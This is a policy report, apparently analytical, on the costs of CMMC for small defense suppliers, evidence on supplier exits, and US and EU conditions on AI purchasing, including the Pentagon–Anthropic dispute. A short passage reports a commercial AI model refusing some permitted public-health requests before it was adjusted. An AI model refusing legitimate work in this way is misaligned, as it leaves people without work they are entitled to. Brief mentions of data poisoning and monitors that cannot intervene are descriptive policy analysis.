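A firm that already has the safeguards pays about $102,000 every three years, or $34,000 a year. At a 10% margin, it needs $340,000 in yearly defense sales to cover that cost. A firm that must spend the full $594,000 over three years needs $1.98 million in yearly defense sales.

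The next table varies the margin and the number of years the firm expects to keep the work. The six-year case includes the cost of a second assessment but does not repeat the other $492,000 of spending. If some of that spending recurs, as it does for licenses and monitoring, the true break-even point is higher.

| Cost and period | 5% margin | 10% margin | 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102,000, one year | $2.04 million | $1.02 million | $680,000 |
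| $102,000, three years | $680,000 | $340,000 | $227,000 |
| $102,000, renewed for six years | $680,000 | $340,000 | $227,000 |
| $594,000, one year | $11.9 million | $5.94 million | $3.96 million |
| $594,000, three years | $3.96 million | $1.98 million | $1.32 million |
| $594,000, renewed for six years | $2.32 million | $1.16 million | $773,000 |

Doubling the margin halves the sales a firm needs. A longer period lowers the sales needed only for spending that the firm does not have to repeat, so the sales needed to cover the assessment alone stop falling after three years, when the assessment must be repeated. Uncertainty about future work matters a lot for a firm that starts from nothing, because it needs three times the sales if it can count on only one year of work.

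A newcomer with a 50% chance of winning has a w of 0.5, which doubles every figure in the table. At a 10% margin over three years, it would need to compete for nearly $4 million of work a year. If the government repaid half of the $594,000, the threshold for an existing supplier would fall from $1.98 million of work a year to $990,000.

For a shop with $1 million in yearly defense sales and a 10% margin, the cost of compliance depends mainly on whether it has already done the work the Pentagon has required since 2017. If it has, certification reduces its yearly profit from $100,000 to $66,000. If it hasn't, and the SBA's figure is right for it, compliance would cost almost twice its profit. That shop would still lose money with outside certification suspended, because the SBA's $388,600 figure for self-assessment comes to about $130,000 a year. It could keep its defense work at a profit only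 by claiming safeguards it doesn't have.

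## Bidding and participation records: whether small suppliers leave

If the cost estimates are roughly right, some small defense suppliers are likely to stop bidding. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many have stopped since CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Most published figures are forecasts, and the best count of departures ends in 2022.

### The forecast of 33,000 to 44,000 departures

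The most specific forecast is that 33,000 to 44,000 companies will leave defense work between 2025 and 2027. It appears to come from Strike Graph's *Five Predictions on CMMC's Impact to the Defense Industrial Base in 2026*. Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, took the Pentagon's estimate of 221,286 defense companies and assumed that 15 to 20% of them would leave. It attributed that range to "economic analysis" but gave no calculation for it and no data on companies that had already left.

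Strike Graph's main example is a machine shop with $400,000 in yearly defense sales that would have to spend over $200,000 to comply. At a 10% margin, those sales earn the shop $120,000 over three years, so it would do better to leave. But if the shop already had the safeguards and needed only an assessment, it could make a small profit by staying. The forecast depends on how many firms are in each position, which Strike Graph did not estimate.

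The 221,286 companies also include many that need only Level 1. If all the departures came from the roughly 80,000 firms expected to need an outside certificate, 41 to 55% of those firms would leave.

According to Strike Graph, the Pentagon's cost analysis assumed that no company would leave. That is also hard to believe, because some firms would lose money by complying.

Other warnings add little evidence. *How CMMC Will Vaporize 39,000 Small Defense Contractors* (Jeff, 2025) gives a figure almost exactly at the midpoint of Strike Graph's range, so it may not be an independent estimate. I-Connect007 reported that 33% of respondents to a survey by IPC, an electronics trade group, expected CMMC to weaken the defense electronics industry, but this is a measure of opinion. According to GovCon Wire, an executive at Summit 7, another compliance company, said that suppliers were already leaving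 or selling themselves to competitors, but the report gives no number.

The low number of certificates is not evidence of departures either, because most firms without one could still bid with a self-assessment.

### The decline that began before CMMC

The Pentagon was losing contractors long before CMMC. *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt and Everhart, 2024) uses federal award records to count prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the Pentagon. It presumes that a company left if it had no contract activity in any later year.

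| Fiscal year | Prime contractors | Change from the year before | Companies that then disappeared from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67,768 | | |
| 2016 | 65,669 | −3.1% | 12,057 |
| 2017 | 63,548 | −3.2% | 11,790 |
| 2018 | 60,502 | −4.8% | 11,885 |
| 2019 | 57,154 | −5.5% | 11,660 |
| 2020 | 53,866 | −5.8% | 11,530 |
| 2021 | 52,018 | −3.4% | 11,083 |
| 2022 | 48,476 | −6.8% | 13,170 |

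The last figure for disappearances is probably too high, because the researchers had only one later year in which a company could reappear.

The decline sped up in fiscal year 2018, when the deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171 passed. Fewer companies entered, while the number that disappeared hardly changed, so the faster decline does not by itself suggest that the security rules drove firms out. By subtraction, there were about 9,900 new or returning companies in 2017, after allowing for those that skipped a year, and about 8,500 a year over the next three years.

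The security rules may have deterred some newcomers, who have to pay for safeguards before they have any defense income. But we can compare arrivals with only one earlier year, and many other things could have discouraged them. Hyatt and Everhart also note research suggesting that the decline reflects a shrinking pool of federal contractors overall, which a Pentagon rule would not explain.

A 2023 survey emailed to about 45,000 companies to find out why they had left received 679 usable replies. About a quarter of respondents had stopped bidding because of something they disliked about working with the Pentagon. Another 19% were still bidding but had not won anything recently. For 11%, the contract had been a one-time job, and for another 11%, the Pentagon had stopped buying what they sold.

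Respondents could name several complaints. They cited bureaucracy 81 times and the tender process 74 times. Only 18 of the 679 companies, fewer than 3%, cited cybersecurity requirements. One described itself as a small shop that could not comply with NIST SP 800-171.

Only about 2% of the companies contacted replied to the survey, and those that had shut down were unlikely to reply. The survey also covers years when the Pentagon rarely checked contractors' security. It is therefore decent evidence that cybersecurity was a minor cause of the earlier decline, but it cannot show how firms respond when their contracts depend on proving their security.

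The replies also suggest that the records overstate departures, because some companies had merged, changed their registration or become subcontractors. Hyatt and Everhart estimated that about 49% of the presumed departures were not real, with a rough range of 34 to 64%. Applying the central estimate to all 83,175 disappearances leaves about 42,600 real departures in seven years, or some 6,000 a year. A raw count of departures in 2026 would therefore reveal little about CMMC's effect, because thousands of companies would have left anyway.

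Small firms disappeared only slightly more often than larger ones, 65% against 59% over the whole period. That comparison is unreliable because the same records label 569 of the 679 respondents as "other than small", although three-quarters of respondents reported under $5 million in revenue and fewer than 50 employees.

### Subcontractors and flow-down

Counts of prime contractors also leave out most of the supply chain. GAO (2026) puts the number of companies that supply the Pentagon at about 200,000, so roughly three-quarters of them probably work only as subcontractors. CMMC reaches these firms through prime contractors, which pass its requirements down to them.

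In principle, the level a subcontractor needs depends on the information it receives. A machine shop that sells ordinary brackets to a radar manufacturer and receives no CUI, for example, shouldn't need Level 2. But the manufacturer may want to send the shop a controlled drawing next year, and certification can take as long as 18 months, according to GovCon Wire. The manufacturer can avoid that delay by demanding Level 2 from the start, and the shop bears the cost. CSIS describes such demands as a kind of insurance for main contractors.

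The Pentagon's marking of documents makes this worse. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that several trade groups and the SBA's Office of Advocacy told the Pentagon that unclear marking leads it and main contractors to impose blanket requirements, even on firms that will never handle CUI. The Office of Advocacy said small businesses raised uncertainty about CUI more often than any other concern.

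Main contractors differ in how much pressure they put on suppliers. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business asked suppliers that receive controlled unclassified information (CUI) for proof of certification by July 30, wherever the Pentagon's contract required it, and warned that those who did not qualify could not take part. Lockheed Martin used a milder incentive, letting suppliers skip a risk questionnaire from July if they attested to a Level 2 assessment, which could be a self-assessment. A small supplier might give up L3Harris's business rather than get certified, but fill in Lockheed's questionnaire.

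CSIS gives no figure for how often subcontractors without CUI face these demands, and the effect on supply is still a prediction. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), for example, warned that passing Level 2 down to specialized medical suppliers threatens to disrupt the healthcare supply chain. It said compliance "could be financially impactful" for small and medium-sized firms but did not say that any had left.

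### The suspension of July 2026

The Pentagon announced the suspension of outside certification in two memos on July 13, 2026. The first, "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion," came from chief information officer Kirsten Davies and created a task force to review the program, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The second came from Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition.

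Davies said high costs, a shortage of assessors and complex regulatory timelines were "actively forcing" newcomers and small businesses to opt out of contracts, MeriTalk reported. She cited reports from the SBA, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. But the SBA's news release says only that many firms had left or considered leaving, not how many did each. The agency had heard from businesses through a tour of manufacturers and a "Red Tape Hotline". These can reveal a real problem, but firms that call such a hotline are not a representative sample.

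CSIS suggests there was also a practical reason to stop, since the Pentagon might otherwise have needed to issue many waivers to keep its purchases on schedule.

Under the memoranda, contracting officers could require nothing stricter than a self-assessment. They also had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from open tenders, and from existing contracts when they next extended or amended them. The Pentagon will not grant waivers from the remaining requirements during the review, according to *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

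Much of the burden on small firms remains despite the suspension. Contractors that handle CUI must still meet NIST SP 800-171, assess themselves, affirm their compliance every year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The government still inspects some of them. Main contractors can also still make their own demands. Secureframe reports that Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their Elbit buyer before canceling an outside assessment.

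Suppliers that leave defense work for other federal customers may not avoid requirements to protect CUI for long. A rule proposed in June 2026 would extend such requirements to nearly every federal contractor and subcontractor, although they would attest to their own compliance.

### The review

The Pentagon task force reviewing CMMC includes officials from the SBA, the White House and several Pentagon offices, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). It had 60 days to study the program, starting with a public request for information. The SBA Office of Advocacy published the request's seven questions, which covered companies' biggest costs, the safeguards that reduced risk most, and possible reforms. None were about whether a company had stopped bidding or lost suppliers.

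*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the more than 1,100 responses ran to over 10,000 pages and that the Pentagon held meetings around the country that drew more than 3,000 people. According to Davies, over half of the respondents favored the pause and some level of reform, but a company can want a cheaper program without wanting to delay it. Firms that had already left defense work also had little reason to respond.

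Besides continuous checks, Davies wants more protection for the equipment that runs factories, which she said CMMC had neglected. This could make suppliers more resilient, but it could also impose new costs on small manufacturers.

Federal News Network reported short- and medium-term steps in October, but larger changes could take years. Summit 7's *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) argued that the government could not finish rewriting the regulations before the 2028 election. Until the rewrite is finished, small firms have to decide whether to invest without knowing what proof the Pentagon will demand.

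### The case against the pause

Opponents of the pause argue that a small supplier can do as much damage as a large one, and CSIS points out that stolen weapons data is just as harmful when a small business loses it. In August 2026, three weeks after the suspension, a manufacturer of connectors for the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems discovered that an attacker had broken into an employee's mailbox. According to Secureframe, the attacker could have reached engineering documents, although the manufacturer found no evidence that they were taken. This incident does not show that certification would have prevented the break-in, but it does show the kind of information at risk in the supply chain.

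The pause also penalizes firms that prepared early. DefenseScoop reported that contractors were hurrying to get certified when the pause was announced. Those that had already paid for an assessment now compete against firms that haven't. Davies replied that money spent on security is well spent, which is true of spending on safeguards but less true of the assessor's fee.

Self-assessment, which is meant to keep small firms in the market, may exclude the more honest ones. If two machine shops have the same weaknesses, but one honestly scores itself 70 and the other claims 110, only the second meets the minimum of 88 and can win a Level 2 contract.

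Many critics would rather fix CMMC than halt it. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, wanted the Pentagon "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements". The Cyber AB supports removing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. Summit 7 favors certifying the IT companies that serve many small contractors, so that each company's clients could rely on the same assessment. The Cyber AB and Summit 7 have a financial interest in CMMC, but shared certification would cut costs while keeping outside checks.

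Subsidies are another option. A Senate defense bill that stalled in July proposed grants of up to $100,000 to help small businesses and newcomers pay for Level 2 assessments. The proposed $50 million would cover only 500 grants at the maximum amount, enough for fewer than 1% of the firms expected to need certificates.

### Small cloud providers

FedRAMP's older route, unlike CMMC, requires a supplier to find an agency sponsor. An agency has little reason to sponsor a service it doesn't use, but it isn't supposed to use the service until the review is done. A startup may have no federal customers to ask, whereas a large software company can approach agencies that already buy its other products.

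Four of the 13 providers that GAO questioned had struggled to find a sponsor, but that is too few to show whether small firms struggle most. The growing total of authorized services doesn't show this either, because small providers' share of it could have risen or fallen.

Providers no longer need a sponsor under FedRAMP 20x, so researchers could use it to test how much that requirement mattered. If sponsorship was the main obstacle, small firms should make up a larger share of new 20x authorizations than of older ones at a similar level. Researchers would have to leave out the pilots, which gave priority to certain AI services and security tools. Even then, 20x differs from the older route in other ways, such as its automated checks, which could help small firms or deter them.

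### Cleaning contracts in Sweden

The best evidence on individual bidding decisions comes from green procurement. In 2009 and 2010, Swedish public bodies ran at least 337 tenders for regular indoor cleaning, mainly of offices and schools. The tenders covered 722 contracts and attracted 4,699 bids from 341 companies. Researchers collected the tender documents and recorded what each buyer required, which companies bid and which bids the buyer rejected.

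The documents contained 28 different green criteria, with an average of 4.5 per tender. The researchers sorted them into six groups:

- an environmental management system, meaning a set of procedures for tracking and reducing a company's environmental impact
- eco-labeled cleaning products
- vehicle standards, such as emission limits or training in fuel-efficient driving
- rules on chemicals
- a statement that the buyer would monitor environmental performance
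- other environmental demands.

A study of departures has to identify companies that could have bid but didn't. For each contract, the researchers treated every company that had bid at least once in the same local labor market as a potential bidder, about 14 companies on average. They then tested whether each criterion changed a company's likelihood of bidding, the number of bids on a contract and the chance that a bid passed the buyer's screening. The first test compared each company's decisions across different tenders, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the result. All three tests also accounted for features such as the size of the job.

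Only the requirement for an environmental management system consistently kept bidders out. This requirement concerns a company's organization and documents rather than its emissions. When buyers imposed it, companies were less likely to bid, contracts attracted fewer bids, and those bids were more likely to fail the screening. Companies could submit their own descriptions of their systems instead of a formal certificate, and the researchers suggest that some of these descriptions were inadequate or hard for buyers to interpret.

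Other criteria had little effect or attracted bidders. Companies were more likely to bid when the buyer wanted eco-labeled products, probably because those that already used them expected an advantage. Contracts with vehicle standards received more bids. Rules on chemicals did not deter companies from bidding but made their bids more likely to fail, perhaps because bidders misunderstood the rules. Bids were more likely to pass when the buyer promised to monitor performance, which may have encouraged companies to prepare more carefully.

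Larger companies bid more often than smaller ones overall, but green criteria mostly left that gap unchanged. Eco-label requirements may even have appealed more to smaller companies.

The researchers concluded that green criteria had at best a weak effect on suppliers' behavior, possibly because the criteria were too easy to meet. If so, lenient criteria kept small firms in the market but gave them no reason to change. Weak enforcement could produce the same pattern. Only 10% of the tenders said that the buyer would follow up on environmental performance, so some companies may have bid without intending to do everything they promised.

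The study could also have missed some companies that the criteria kept out. Buyers chose their own criteria, and a city that expected plenty of bidders could demand more of them. Its tenders would still attract many bids, even if the criteria had deterred some companies. The researchers also could not identify companies that never bid for a public cleaning contract in those two years. They got broadly similar results when they treated all 341 companies as potential bidders everywhere, but that list still left out any company that had given up on public work.

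A stronger study would follow the same buyers over time. If one city added a criterion to its next cleaning contract and a similar city did not, researchers could compare how the number of small bidders changed in each. They could also check whether the firms that stopped bidding had closed, moved to private work or become subcontractors.

### Measured and predicted departures

Data show that the number of prime contractors fell before CMMC and that Swedish contracts requiring an environmental management system received fewer bids. There is credible testimony that some small firms have left defense work because of CMMC and that some have had trouble finding a FedRAMP sponsor, but nobody has established how many. Claims that CMMC will remove tens of thousands of suppliers are predictions.

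The Pentagon could count how many small suppliers leave instead of relying on those predictions. CMMC exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so companies that sell only such products could serve as a comparison group. For example, the yearly departure rate might rise from 10% to 14% among small contractors that handle CUI, and from 10% to 11% among similar exempt firms. CMMC would then account for about three percentage points of the increase, or 2,400 departures a year if 80,000 firms were affected.

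Subcontractors are harder to track, but they too must file CMMC assessments and affirm their compliance every year. When an affirmation lapses, the Pentagon could ask the firm whether it had left defense work and why. It should also ask firms that start an assessment but never finish it, since some suppliers will give up before they win their first contract.

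## Contract records: AI purchasing conditions so far and how suppliers responded

Governments have only recently begun to write conditions for AI into their purchases, so there are many rules but few documented results. Some rules address how reliably a system behaves, some protect data or models from theft, and one requires political neutrality. The Pentagon's best-known condition removes the limits a supplier sets on military use of its AI.

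| Condition | Main concern | Who checks | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House buying memorandum, April 2025 | Performance, risk and data rights | The agency, or the supplier under its supervision | In force |
| White House neutrality memorandum, December 2025 | Political neutrality | The agency, mostly from the supplier's documents | In force until December 2027, unless extended |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause, 2026 | Control of government data | The government customer | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
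| Defense authorization act for 2026, section 1513 | Security of AI systems | Not settled in the act | Law since December 2025, but needs a framework and contract rules |
| Pentagon "any lawful use" term, January 2026 | Freedom of use | Nobody needs to, since the supplier only has to agree | Ordered for all Pentagon AI contracts |
| California guidelines, 2024 | Risks of generative AI | The state agency buying the system | Issued to state agencies |
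| EU model clauses, 2025 | Safety and fundamental rights | The public buyer | Voluntary |

### Two White House memoranda

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the general rules for federal agencies. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

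If a benefits office buys a model that flags suspicious claims, the contract must forbid the supplier from training its commercial models on the office's non-public data without consent. It must also give the office enough access and time to test the model regularly. The office has to run independent tests on its own data, such as old claims whose outcomes it knows, and should keep that data from the supplier.

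The strictest terms cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Contracts for these uses must ensure compliance with the minimum risk practices in a companion memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

The hidden tests come closest to a safety check of all the American conditions. Like the unannounced re-checks of factories in Gujarat, they make it harder for a supplier to prepare for the inspection. But an agency may let the supplier run the tests itself, as long as the agency monitors them closely and gets detailed results. The memorandum also encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers correct unacceptable behavior or return to an earlier version of a model.

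The second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns political neutrality and carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI". It covers large language models, the kind of AI that answers questions in ordinary language. Answers to factual questions must be truthful and indicate any uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into their models' answers.

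Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. They must ask each supplier for four things:

- its acceptable use policy, which lists the uses it forbids
- a summary of the model, its data or the whole system, often with known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers.

An agency can ask for more, including the results of the supplier's own bias tests and any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memorandum tells agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment. This might make it easier for prosecutors to bring a False Claims Act case over a false statement.

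The memorandum sets no neutrality score that a model must reach. Large developers commonly publish use policies and model summaries for all their customers, so many can comply by sending those documents. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, before they use an option to extend one.

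### The GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a single clause can reach many suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March, was meant for every such contract that offers AI. It covered disclosure, data rights, security and performance, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

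The draft would also have overridden any conflicting terms about AI, including sellers' commercial licenses, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Suppliers usually use such terms to limit how their AI may be used. The draft could therefore have affected those limits across the civilian government, as well as how suppliers handled data.

Industry objected, and GSA backed down on several points. It first postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A revised version in June covered only large language models and focused on government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protections for suppliers, such as an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA terminates a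 contract.

The revision would still impose substantial duties on contractors that process government data through these models, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Contractors were still commenting on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Because the clause is still only proposed, there is no compliance to measure. The documented change is to the clause itself, which suppliers persuaded GSA to narrow.

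### AI security and CMMC

Congress ordered a security condition for military AI in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards, and then to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI to follow them. The standards must cover the whole system, including its source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's permission.

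The framework must address risks such as theft, tampering, disloyal employees and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It gives priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to what national security systems have. Like a FedRAMP review, this condition concerns security, not how the model behaves.

The law requires the Pentagon to build on existing programs, including CMMC, only "to the maximum extent feasible". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) suggests a tighter link, describing the law as an order to put the framework into defense contract rules and CMMC. The law does not specify whether suppliers, outside assessors or officials should check compliance. If the Pentagon uses CMMC in its present form, AI companies would mostly assess themselves, since outside certification is suspended.

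The act sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, but it required a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. A related section ordered a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development, so it can choose lighter requirements. There is no evidence yet that section 1513 has changed a supplier's security.

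### California and the European Union

California's governor ordered state agencies in 2023 to prepare for generative AI, and the state issued purchasing guidelines in March 2024. Suppliers must disclose generative AI in what they offer and describe it on a standard form. The purchasing agency's technology chief assesses the risk before the purchase. The disclosure requirement makes it harder for a supplier to add AI to a product without telling the buyer, but disclosure alone doesn't make the product safer.

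The EU's model clauses require more of suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised them in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. Under the full version, the supplier promises to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, let people oversee the system, and provide suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. The buyer can also reserve a right to audit.

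The European clauses are voluntary, like many green targets, so buyers may change or ignore them. Nobody appears to have published measurements of what suppliers changed under these clauses or the Californian guidelines.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Purchasing conditions can also work against safeguards. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the company's limits on Claude's use led to a national security designation.

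Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means killing without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use.

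For two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025, before the program began prioritizing AI services. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

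On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without its usage limits, which would mean treating Claude as essential despite the threat to label its supplier a national security risk.

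Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

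Agencies quickly cut off access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It had a reason to give a high figure, but even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly maximum of its Pentagon agreement.

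Hegseth's announcement changed the participation rule by putting at risk Anthropic's private sales to every defense contractor, as well as its government sales. Anthropic still refused to give up the two limits, and the value of the contract alone makes that hard to explain. It told the court that giving them up would contradict its founding purpose.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement security laws. The California court suspended the measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. It was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

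On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the law on supply chain risks. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier but objected to the much broader punishment.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a national security risk, whether the department or its contractors installed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

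Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but reject the wider ban on agencies and contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

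### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military fights, within the law. If a company that sells a critical system keeps a say over its lawful uses, commanders could be left unsure what they may do. Thayer, who had backed the government in the appeals court, stressed this operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

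Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that an AI model is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges gave weight to the technology's unpredictability at the May hearing.

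Anthropic responds that it knows how Claude fails and was describing what the model could safely do. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded in that case that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, and then based its argument on its lack of trust in the company.

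Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

The Pentagon's worry about commanders is a good reason to buy from another supplier or to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in its payroll office, for example. The government's later conduct also fits poorly with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

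### What other AI companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If officials follow his January order, any company that signs a new AI contract with the Pentagon must accept the "any lawful use" term.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, though he was describing a competitor that had just gained from his company's exclusion.

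A technical safeguard could be stronger than Anthropic's written limits if OpenAI controls it and it can block requests, but weaker if the contract permits every lawful use and the safeguard stops only obvious abuse. A lawful request that conflicted with OpenAI's policy would test this, but no such case is publicly known.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations.

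### What suppliers have changed

The clearest change in a supplier's terms came when Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use in response to the Pentagon's condition. The record doesn't show how often anyone had wanted to do what those restrictions prohibited, so the practical effect is unknown.

Anthropic had also changed its product for government customers. Its commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores the risk of each request but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

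Some of these changes make sense, since a public health agency, for example, has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But the changes also show that a separate government version can have fewer safeguards than the commercial one, whereas providers seeking FedRAMP authorization usually built a separate version to add safeguards.

The two White House memoranda set rules, but no one has measured their effects. The neutrality memorandum would be hard to evaluate even with good data. Researchers could compare models' answers to political questions before and after March 2026, but developers release new models for many reasons and often sell the same model to all customers. Companies that don't sell to the US government could serve as a comparison group, though they may differ in other ways.

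The buying memorandum should produce better evidence, because agencies must be able to test systems repeatedly. If a benefits office ran the same hidden test every quarter, it could see whether the supplier's model flagged fewer honest claimants after a complaint. However, the memorandum guarantees only that agencies can share test results internally, so outsiders may never see them.

### How cities buy AI

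Research suggests that many local government purchases of AI bypass such conditions. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that city departments can acquire AI without a formal tender, for example by making a small purchase or accepting a free tool. The supplier then never receives the clauses in the city's standard tender documents.

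Interviews with 19 people can't show how common this is, but they explain how a city could have a strict AI policy and still buy AI without applying it. The sales at stake (R) in the participation rule include only purchases made through the channel where the condition applies.

Cities have tried to strengthen their position with suppliers by all asking the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments that San José launched in 2023, offers members a standard fact sheet on which suppliers describe a system's purpose, training data and performance. A supplier can reuse its answers across many cities, which lowers its costs and makes a refusal to answer more noticeable.

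A completed fact sheet shows only that the supplier answered the questions. The supplier may have tested its system for the first time because a city asked, or it may have copied existing figures from an old brochure. No published study seems to distinguish between these cases. The coalition's members could learn more by asking suppliers when they ran each test and by keeping incomplete fact sheets. If the same suppliers later filled the gaps with results from tests dated after the first request, the cities would have some evidence that their questions had changed what suppliers do.

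## Reasoning by comparison: which findings carry over to AI safety conditions

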